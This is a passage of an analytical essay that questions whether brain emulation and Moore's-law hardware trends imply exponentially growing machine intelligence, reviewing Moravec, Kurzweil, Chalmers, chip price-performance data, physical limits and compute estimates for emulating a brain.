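# Brain Emulation, Moore's Law and the Case Against Assuming Exponential Machine Intelligence

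## The claim, its terms and its steps

Brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's behaviour. For the human brain it remains a proposal. Some forecasters have used the history of computing to predict what would follow if it succeeded. Suppose an emulation runs today at the speed of the living brain. Computers have long doubled in power about every two years, so the same emulation should run twice as fast in two years, four times as fast in four, and about a thousand times as fast in twenty. People who connect their own brains to computers would benefit too. All these faster minds could then work on better computers, which would make the minds faster still.

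Defenders of this view usually conclude that once a mind runs on a computer, or partly on one, its intelligence, and not only its speed, will grow as fast as computing power does. This conclusion combines several claims from chip manufacturing, neuroscience, computer design and the study of intelligence, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others.

### The terms

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes emulation as simulation of a system's internal processes in enough detail to replicate "approximate patterns of the system's behaviour". An emulation is judged by how well it matches the original, so a perfect emulation of a mediocre chess player is also a mediocre chess player. Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities. He assumes that a system which runs faster, with no other relevant change, has not become more intelligent,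 though someone could choose to count speed as part of intelligence. The choice of definition does not change what a faster emulation could do, but using both definitions in one argument makes a gain in speed look like a gain in ability.

An extended brain is a living brain connected to computing hardware so that part of its thinking happens outside it. The connection may be an implant or ordinary use, such as using a phone for arithmetic.

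Exponential growth is multiplication by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time. If a quantity starts at C₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T).

The doubling time T matters a great deal. Over ten years, doubling every two years gives a factor of 32, while doubling every year gives 1,024. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but nobody would call the result a wealth explosion. It takes about seventy years to double. The same post puts the historical growth of computing power at 60% a year, which doubles it roughly every eighteen months. The forecasters therefore need a short doubling time that lasts, because exponential growth alone gives their forecast little support.

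Moore's law is the usual source for that doubling time, and it has more than one version. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, each the number of components per integrated circuit at which the cost per component was lowest. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, published in April 1965, he extended the line to 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, which is ten annual doublings from about 64. In the passage that the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan reproduces in *Moore's Law proposed*, he gave the rate as "roughly a factor of two per year" and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for the rate to change much within ten years.

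In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised the estimate to a doubling every two years, which is what most people now mean by the law. According to the entry on Moore's law at LessWrong, a community website, the popular figure of eighteen months comes from David House, an Intel executive, who was talking about the overall performance of chips.

Moore's count of components does not measure how fast a computer completes a given task. Kurzweil (2001) links the two in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he says that electrons have less distance to travel on a denser chip, so circuits "also run twice as fast" and computing power quadruples overall. The idea that each new machine runs the same emulation faster depends heavily on this doubling of speed, which Moore's count does not include.

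Many forecasters prefer to track price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar buys. This is a sensible way to estimate when a given amount of computing will become affordable, but it doesn't distinguish faster machines from cheaper ones. Price-performance doubles if the same money buys a machine that finishes each step in half the time, which makes an emulation run faster. It also doubles if the price of the same machine halves, which makes the emulation cheaper but no faster.

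### Moravec's version

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was early to tie machine intelligence to the hardware trend. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected a personal computer to have the computing power of a human brain in about forty years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he compared the retina with robot vision programs that do a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He reasoned that humanlike machines would make economic sense only if they cost less than humans, so he extended the curve of computing power per dollar and estimated that a machine of that power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

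Moravec thought intelligence would follow the hardware because he blamed computers for artificial intelligence's decades of disappointing results. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but shrinking budgets and a growing number of research groups kept the typical AI program at about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990 the power available to such programs rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and in those years machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book of the same year, he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

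This evidence is suggestive, but it is a correlation over one thaw, and the researchers of the 1990s also had thirty more years of ideas to draw on. In the exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson found a further gap. He asked whose computing power was supposed to set the pace, which "computing improves exponentially" leaves unclear. If it is the machine on the median researcher's desk, then giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up the field. If it is the largest machine any researcher can use, the relevant curve depends on budgets as well as chips.

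Moravec's forecast also supports brain emulation less than it may appear to. His 100 million MIPS, spread over 100 billion neurons, comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too little to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that would do the work of assemblies of a thousand neurons. His prediction for the 2020s concerned the hardware for humanlike robots, not the copying of a person's brain.

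### Kurzweil's version

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition, generalised the trend into the law of accelerating returns, which he named in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and set out in the 2001 essay. He argued that evolutionary processes, in which he includes technology, progress exponentially because the more capable methods produced at one stage are used to create the next. In a restatement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he used computers as his example. Engineers designed the first ones on paper, but computers now work out many details of their successors.

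On this account, Moore's law describes only one in a series of technologies. Each follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end, and when one flattens another takes over. Kurzweil bases this on a chart of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. To answer him, a critic therefore has to show that no successor will keep up the pace, not just that transistors cannot shrink for ever.

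Kurzweil also wrote the law down as a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = C₁W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, so that dW/dt = C₂V. Putting one into the other gives

dW/dt = C₁C₂W,

whose solution is exponential growth at the rate C₁C₂. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well and concludes that the growth rate itself must rise exponentially, a "double exponential". (The formula he prints for this case has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, but his assumptions, solved directly, do yield the double exponential.)

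The result depends on the model's constants staying constant. If power rose only with the square root of knowledge, the same feedback would make knowledge grow as the square of time and computing power grow linearly. Kurzweil regards proportionality as a cautious assumption because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. That is a fair point about innovations already made, but it leaves open whether the next one will be as easy to find. In the model, knowledge also comes only from computation, with no researchers, factories or experiments.

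Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity and used it to predict that a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. A ten-billion-fold increase is about 33 doublings, so these dates require computing power per dollar to double every nine or ten months for 26 years. If it doubled every two years instead, the increase would take about 66 years, moving the later date to roughly 2089.

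He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the rest to come from studying the brain. He thought brain scanners would improve under the same law, as gene sequencing had, and that researchers would have complete maps of the relevant detail of the human brain in the 2020s. They could use the maps to design better algorithms or, more controversially, to re-create a particular person's mind in a computer. He also predicted that thinking would become partly biological and partly not, with the biological share shrinking.

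Kurzweil writes that once a computer reaches the human level, it will "necessarily soar past it", because machines can copy what they have learned to one another in moments, their circuits are far faster than neurons, and they remember without error. These are real advantages, but none of them shows that intelligence rises in step with computing power.

His best-known illustration has the same gap. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom a year would be like a millennium. Later they become a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, and make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so speed alone accounts for the century of progress. The millionfold increase in intelligence, whose meaning is unclear, adds nothing to the calculation.

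Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) follows nearly this order: the law, the computing capacity of the brain, its reverse engineering, and finally uploading. He returned to the theme in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and his forecasts have changed little. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting AI to do everything a human can do by 2029, and as saying that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with it. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, or sixty years of Moore's law at the 1975 rate.

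### The argument in steps

Neither man numbers his premises. Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Computing keeps improving exponentially.
2. It reaches the amount that a brain emulation needs, and good enough brain scans and neuron models arrive too.
3. Further improvement makes emulations faster, or makes them cheaper and so more numerous.
4. Extended brains gain from the improvement in the same way.
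5. More computing means more intelligence.
6. The gains feed back into progress, including progress in computing.

Some of the steps can fail without undermining the others. Emulations could speed up even if implants turned out to be useless, so the case for emulated brains does not need step 4. Extended brains require no emulation and would be unaffected if step 2 failed. The feedback in step 6 might come from speed or numbers alone, even if no mind were cleverer than the person it came from. But the main conclusion, that intelligence itself grows at the pace of computing, requires step 5, the step for which Moravec and Kurzweil offer the least support. Chalmers is sympathetic to the wider idea but denies that step 5 holds for emulation alone, because beyond a certain point, emulating a brain better does not produce a more intelligent system.

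### Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion

People often conflate this argument with an older one, which the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965 in an article published as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is such an activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion".

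Good does not mention transistors or doubling times in his reasoning. Chalmers restates the argument and finds that it depends on the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls a proportionality thesis. The thesis could fail, but for reasons that have little to do with the price of chips. A 10% gain in one generation might lead to only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after, so that the total improvement would be modest. Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machine minds design faster hardware, and notes that either could happen without the other.

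He borrows a classification from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who assigns Kurzweil to a school of "accelerating change" and Good to a school of the "intelligence explosion". Accelerating change is a thesis about trends in technology as a whole. It doesn't require machines that design their successors, and anyone who trusts the curve can extrapolate it to predict a date. The intelligence explosion is a thesis about that mechanism, and it doesn't provide a date. Either could happen without the other. Computing could improve smoothly for a century with human engineers doing all the design work, and a sufficiently able program might still find ways to rewrite itself even if chips stopped improving tomorrow.

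Several defenders of the intelligence explosion do not rely on Moore's law. Yudkowsky, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, calls it "a red herring" and does not think it can forecast when AI will arrive. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon defended an intelligence explosion in their survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) without assuming that Moore's law would continue. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a restatement from the research organisation Forethought, starts from AI that can accelerate research and suggests that a century of technological progress might then fit into a few years.

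Refuting the exponential argument would therefore not refute Good's argument, and evidence that self-improvement tapers off would not by itself show that growth in computing power per dollar will change. The two arguments overlap only at step 6, where the minds that better computers have made possible work on the next improvement.

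## Whether the exponential trend in computing will continue

The argument begins with the claim that computing keeps improving exponentially. Engineers have improved several properties of computers over the past sixty years, each at its own rate, and people call most of these trends Moore's law. Some have barely slowed while others have slowed a great deal, so a forecast depends on which trend the forecaster extrapolates.

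### The trends behind the name

Moore's own trend, the number of components on a chip, has held up best. Moore started from about 64 components in 1965, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. That is roughly 30 doublings in 57 years, or one every 1.9 years. Chipmakers achieved this partly by making chips larger, though, and packing transistors more tightly is getting harder. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites the semiconductor industry's 2022 roadmap, which projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If the other dimension shrinks in proportion, density will rise by about 60%, which is less than one doubling in about 15 years. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu consider the projection pessimistic and think that much smaller transistors are physically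 possible.

Until about 2005, smaller transistors also brought faster chips at no cost in heat. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues had explained why in 1974. A transistor that switches f times a second at voltage V uses power of roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance, the charge it takes on for each volt. Suppose engineers shrink every length by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. Then C falls by 1.4, V² falls by 2, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often, so its power halves. It also takes up half the area. A chip of the same size now holds twice as many transistors, runs about 40% faster and gives off no more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. Even in its best years it delivered less than the doubling of speed that Kurzweil attached to each doubling of transistors.

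Dennard scaling ended when the voltage stopped falling. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) explains that transistors running at very low voltages leak current when they should be off, and that the insulating layer that controls the switching was by then only several atoms thick. At a fixed voltage, a smaller transistor that switches faster uses as much power as the one it replaces, so twice as many transistors give off twice the heat. In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have been too awkward to cool. An earlier industry roadmap had projected 10 GHz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Chipmakers kept clock rates roughly constant and used the extra transistors for more processor cores working in parallel, and later for circuits that specialise in one kind of arithmetic.

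Improvements in energy efficiency slowed at around the same time. According to earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite, the number of operations a computer performs per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Over a decade, the older rate multiplies efficiency by about 100 and the newer rate by about 13.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record of price-performance. It rates 253 computing devices by how quickly each could complete a standard set of tasks, relative to a person working by hand. The price of a calculation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, nearly all of it after the early 1940s. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), found that computer power grew 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 19 months. The rate varied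 considerably over that period. Computing per dollar doubled every 2.4 years between the typical machines of the 1970s and those of the 1980s, and every eleven months over the following decade.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued this work to 2022 using industry benchmark scores and the prices of individual chips. For CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, they found a marked slowdown after 2005 and a further one after 2015. On average across four benchmarks, computing per dollar took about 21 years to double at the rate of 2015 to 2022. Much of this is due to one benchmark on which the cost of computing rose, and without it the doubling time is nearer eight years. Both rates are much slower than Moore's law. GPUs, which began as graphics chips and perform many simple operations in parallel, improved faster. Their computing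 per dollar doubled every 2.1 years before 2015 and every 3.7 years afterwards.

The latest figure for chips built for AI is more encouraging. *Chip performance per dollar*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 1.7 years. This does not show that the old pace has returned, because the measures differ. Coyle and Hampton counted 32-bit operations on GPUs, as did the chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Epoch AI counts peak operations in whatever number format suits the chip, weighted by the number of bits. Some of the recovery may therefore reflect chips that devote more of their area to the low-precision arithmetic AI uses. A brain emulation that needed higher precision would gain less from these chips.

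In Nordhaus's data, the fast memory of a typical machine doubled every 1.3 years between the 1980s and the 1990s, and every 1.7 years from then to the early 2000s. But programs also have to move data to and from memory, which takes energy. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules for fetching one bit from a computer's main memory and about 0.15 for a whole 16-bit arithmetic operation, so fetching a 16-bit number uses some 500 times as much energy as operating on it. Much of that energy goes into charging wires, and the capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wiring stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. Doubling the arithmetic a chip can do may also do little to speed up a program that spends most of its time reading memory.

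| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | 1965 to 2022 | 1.9 years | Moore; Ho and colleagues |
| Operations per joule | 1946 to 2000 | 1.5 years | Ho and colleagues |
| Operations per joule | since 2000 | 2.7 years | Ho and colleagues |
| Fast memory per machine | 1990s to 2000–06 | 1.7 years | Nordhaus |
| Computing per dollar, all machines | 1980s to 1990s | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
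| Computing per dollar, all machines | 1990s to 2000–06 | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
| Computing per dollar, CPUs | 2000 to 2005 | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Computing per dollar, CPUs | 2005 to 2015 | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Computing per dollar, CPUs | 2015 to 2022 | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Computing per dollar, GPUs | 2006 to 2015 | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Computing per dollar, GPUs | 2015 to 2022 | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
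| Computing per dollar, AI chips | 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

A slowdown in silicon chips would not worry Kurzweil much, because he sees integrated circuits as the fifth in a series of technologies, each following an S-curve, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. As engineers exhausted the potential of each technology, they had a growing incentive to develop the next. He expected three-dimensional circuits to follow flat chips. The blog post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) goes further and argues that the pace of progress is independent of the economy, because the Great Depression and the two World Wars did not meaningfully affect the curve.

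Nordhaus's data on the price of computing don't fit a single exponential across the whole century. Between the late nineteenth century and the machines of 1900 to 1939, the price fell by only about 1% a year. After the Second World War, it fell by tens of per cent a year. The largest change in the trend came during the war. When Nordhaus tested for a change, the most likely date was 1944, although he could not exclude the neighbouring years.

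Kurzweil can reply that he never claimed a single exponential. His double exponential starts slowly and steepens, so it also predicts sluggish progress in 1910. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, put this to a statistical test. They took six series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had compiled in 2006, covering storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation, each measured both in absolute terms and in relation to cost. Five of the six reach back into the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee had treated all six as roughly exponential. Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-breaking machines, as Koh and Magee had, and fitted the curve

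y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

in which the shape parameter λ decides how growth behaves. As λ approaches zero the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks steadily until performance becomes infinite at a finite date.

In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant margin, so the researchers rejected the plain exponential every time, which supports Kurzweil. They then compared their curve with a double exponential and with a pair of exponentials joined at a break. The double exponential ranked third, but the results were too close to establish which curve was best. The curves nearly coincide over the historical record but diverge widely a few decades beyond it. One of them leads to infinite performance, which is physically impossible, so it must eventually fail even if it describes the past. The series also end in the early 2000s,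 before most of the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton measured.

The succession of technologies is weaker evidence than the curve itself. Five technologies give only four transitions, and on Nordhaus's dates all four fall within about three decades: relays appear in 1939, vacuum tubes in 1942, transistors in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971. There has been no transition since. More than half of the fall in the price of computing between the early twentieth century and 2006, counted in halvings, came after the 1970s, during the fifth technology. In each earlier transition, engineers had working machines of the new kind before they gave up the old. Vacuum-tube computers were still appearing in 1961, five years after the first transistor machines in the data. In 2014, Markov surveyed the candidates to replace silicon and judged that silicon, even while slowing, still outpaced the most viable of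 them.

A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new technology raises the ceiling by about the same factor and arrives after about the same delay. The shape of an S-curve doesn't guarantee either condition. Kurzweil infers this regularity from the historical data, so the series of S-curves describes the exponential trend but gives no independent reason to expect it to continue.

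Still, extrapolating a trend is a reasonable way to forecast technology. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the data available at past dates to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They found that long-term trends tend to persist, despite occasional breaks, but differ greatly between technologies. The price of a solar panel fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, the price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years, and nuclear electricity generally became more expensive.

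Their model replaces the smooth line of Moore's law with a random walk. Let y be the logarithm of cost. Each year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n.

The shock does not fade. If a factory process disappoints this year, next year's progress starts from the worse position. Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from m years of data and the shocks have standard deviation K. It follows from the model that the forecast for τ years ahead has an error variance of

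K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term reflects the accumulation of future shocks, and the τ²/m term reflects the error in the estimated slope, which is multiplied by the length of the forecast. For example, with K = 0.15 and twenty years of data, a forecast that computing will improve 1,024-fold in the next twenty years has a standard error of a factor of 2.6 in either direction, or a range of roughly 400-fold to 2,600-fold. Forecasters who predict a date for a given machine ought to include a similar range, which is wider if the shocks tend to come in runs.

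### Exponentials and S-curves

A random walk allows for shocks around a trend but has no ceiling. Many growth processes do have one, and the standard way to model them is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of L. After a time in which an exponential would have doubled n times, the logistic stands at

N = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−n)).

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
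|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 16,120 |

After six doublings, the exponential and the lower logistic differ by about 6%. Measurements of computing performance are not accurate enough to detect this difference. Nordhaus found that estimates for some early machines varied by as much as a factor of three. An observer with data only from this early period therefore could not tell which curve the quantity was following, even by fitting both. Yet after another eight doublings, the exponential is seventeen times as high as the logistic.

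The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has made this his main objection to Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argues that growth in nature follows S-curves, and that what looks like an exponential is the early part of one. The argument is sound as a warning, but it can't be used to predict when computing will slow. The last column of the table shows that a ceiling of a million still has almost no effect after ten doublings, so early data can neither locate a ceiling nor rule one out. Kurzweil also accepts that each technology has its S-curve. He and Modis disagree about whether the whole series has one too, and the computing data can't settle that yet.

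Modis also objects to the evidence Kurzweil draws from outside computing. Kurzweil plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer and shows that the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. But someone has to choose the events, and people know far more about the last century than about the Cambrian period. They are likely to list the telephone and the computer separately while treating a hundred million years of evolution as one step. Such a list would show acceleration even if the underlying rate of change had been constant.

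In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and showing that they all produce much the same line. This shows that he didn't pick the events to suit his theory, but it does less to answer the objection, because the compilers all lived in the same period and would tend to favour recent events in the same way. Modis later tested what the exponential trend predicted. In 2021 he wrote that it implied about five new milestones in the previous twenty years on the scale of the transistor or nuclear energy, and that he could find none. His count also depends on personal judgement, and he made it before most of the recent progress in AI.

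### Physical limits

Physics can be used to estimate the ceiling on computing's energy efficiency. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so each takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 240 million times Landauer's minimum for a single bit. That would leave room for 28 doublings of efficiency, but the real margin must be smaller because one operation erases many bits.

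Kurzweil concedes that computing has physical limits but thinks they are too distant to affect his forecasts. He would have a fair case if Landauer's bound were the relevant limit, but Markov calls bounds of this kind loose. Some physicists have used still more basic constants, such as the speed of light, to estimate that Moore's law could continue for another 150 or even 600 years, but such results are too weak to constrain any practical computer. The industry consensus at the time, which took manufacturing and cost into account, was that Moore's law would end in 10 to 20 years, between 2024 and 2034.

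Engineering forecasts have also been too pessimistic, which is a reason for caution about predictions of the end of silicon. The standard optical limit suggests that a laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres cannot print features of 65 nanometres. Chipmakers did it by distorting the stencils so that the blurred image came out right, and they went on to use the same wavelength for the 14-nanometre generation.

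Ho and colleagues looked for a tighter limit on energy by asking what the best possible chip of the present kind would use. By the present kind they mean CMOS, the standard silicon technology, working digitally and turning the energy of each switch into heat. They add up two costs for each operation:

E = Q × N + c × L × N × V².

Q is the energy that one transistor loses when it switches, and N is the number of transistors that must switch. The remaining part is the energy needed to charge the wires, where c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of wire per transistor and V is the voltage. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably. Even a 4-bit multiplication switches at least 30 transistors, and control circuits could raise that to 3,000.

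Nobody knows the best achievable value of any of these quantities, so they gave each one a range and sampled from the ranges many times. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. Reaching that limit would take 7.7 more doublings, or about 21 years at 2.7 years each, so efficiency would stop improving in the mid-2040s. One standard deviation on either side gives 5.4 to 10 doublings, with improvement ending between about 2037 and 2050.

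The limit on energy efficiency also limits how far the price of computing can fall. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years at full power cost about $3,000. If manufacturers gave the chips away, electricity would be the only remaining cost, and computing would be only eleven times cheaper. Reaching the central estimate of the efficiency limit would cut the cost by a further factor of 207. Together, these reductions would make computing about 2,300 times cheaper, or eleven doublings of computing per dollar, if the price of electricity stayed the same. Kurzweil's forecast of a ten-billion-fold gain by 2049 requires 33 doublings.

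This calculation is rough and covers only chips of the present type. Reversible computing, in which a circuit recovers most of the energy of each switch instead of releasing it as heat, would not be subject to Landauer's bound or the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Researchers have built small circuits of this kind, but Markov reports that they worked only near absolute zero and apparently failed to scale up. He also notes that quantum computers, though they may be useful for some problems, are not generally faster at ordinary tasks such as sorting.

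Kurzweil's own candidate, the three-dimensional chip, stacks circuits to shorten the wires between them, so the wires take less energy to charge. But the transistors in each layer still give off heat, and a thick stack has little surface through which to lose it. Markov also draws on a result about parallel computers whose parts communicate at a finite speed. If the best flat machine needs 1,000 steps for a task, a machine that can extend without limit in three dimensions might need about 180. This one-time improvement is worthwhile, but it amounts to less than three doublings and would not sustain an exponential trend for long.

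### The hardware market to 2026

None of these limits has stopped progress so far. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), gives the same rate. The price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), because software has improved as well as chips.

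Price-performance improved unevenly. It rose by only about 6% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Older models hardly became cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Buyers got more performance per dollar mainly by paying more for much better chips. The GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar rose 37-fold over those nine years, again doubling about every 1.7 years.

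Part of the price of AI chips is profit, so prices could fall without any advance in engineering. Google's TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own use, delivers more than twice the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. However, Epoch AI's price for the TPU is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. More competition might bring the average closer to the TPU's level, but that would be a one-time gain.

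The figures for 2026 are less certain. From late 2025, AI data centres bought up much of the supply of memory chips, making them scarce and expensive. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in the fourth quarter of 2025, so it could not show much of the effect. The series also covers only the price of the chip module, not the rest of the server or the electricity, and is based on peak performance rather than what a real program achieves. A buyer in 2026 could therefore have paid more for useful computing even if the trend in the specifications continued.

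Total computing has grown much faster than computing per dollar, mostly because spending has risen. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025, a factor of 16. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 over the same period. Together, these increased the computing sold each quarter fortyfold, with larger budgets accounting for about three-quarters of the doublings. A forecaster who treats the whole increase as technical progress will overestimate how quickly a single emulation would become affordable. Spending can't grow sixteenfold every three years for long, because it would soon exceed the whole economy's output.

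Electricity may become a constraint before money does. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing about 2.5-fold a year. If energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, each year's new chips must draw nearly twice as much electricity as the previous year's. In 2014, when data centres used about 2% of American electricity, Markov warned that their use could not keep doubling every year because power stations take time to build. The largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt each, and Epoch AI estimates that a company can build one that size in about two years. The industry has found enough power so far, but a shortage would limit how much computing could run at once, even if each new chip were still better value than the last.

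## What an emulated brain needs: computing, scans and neuron models

The second step of the argument requires enough computing, brain scans and neuron models for an emulation. Forecasters have made many estimates of the computing needed, ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10³⁰ operations per second. They have paid less attention to scans and models, which have so far held emulation back more than computing has.

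### How much computing a brain needs

Moravec based his figure of 100 million MIPS on the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the total is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much work per gram as the retina, and that programmers could replace it with equally compact code.

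Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. In his 2001 essay, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10¹⁶ for a machine that does what a brain does and 10¹⁹ for a copy of a particular person, which would have to reproduce neurons and their connections in finer detail.

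Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did not settle on one number. Their *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which people in the field call the roadmap, gives a separate estimate for each level of detail. If a brain contains N parts of the chosen kind, each update of a part takes k operations, and the computer makes f updates a second, then the requirement is

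C = N × k × f.

A model that treats whole groups of neurons as units needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. One that follows the spikes, or electrical pulses, that individual neurons use to signal needs 10¹⁸. One that reproduces the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches and ion channels needs 10²², and models that track proteins inside the cell need far more. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the first comparable review since the roadmap. It quotes the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ and calls the true requirement "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs.

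In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks with the right software. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. Like Moravec's, his estimate doesn't cover the computing power needed to copy a particular brain, which could be much higher.

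Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of two models of their own. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point. The other divides it into five electrical compartments and includes synapses, the junctions between neurons, that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. They found that the arithmetic for a human brain would need a large cluster, but no more computing power than Colossus, the machine xAI built from 100,000 H100 chips, which has a theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ operations a second.

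A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and simulations commonly update each one every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. With the lower count and an assumed ten operations per update, a simulation would need roughly 10¹⁹ operations a second. Kurzweil assumed the same number of connections but allowed each one 200 calculations a second instead of 100,000, so his estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ is 500 times smaller.

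### What the uncertainty costs in years

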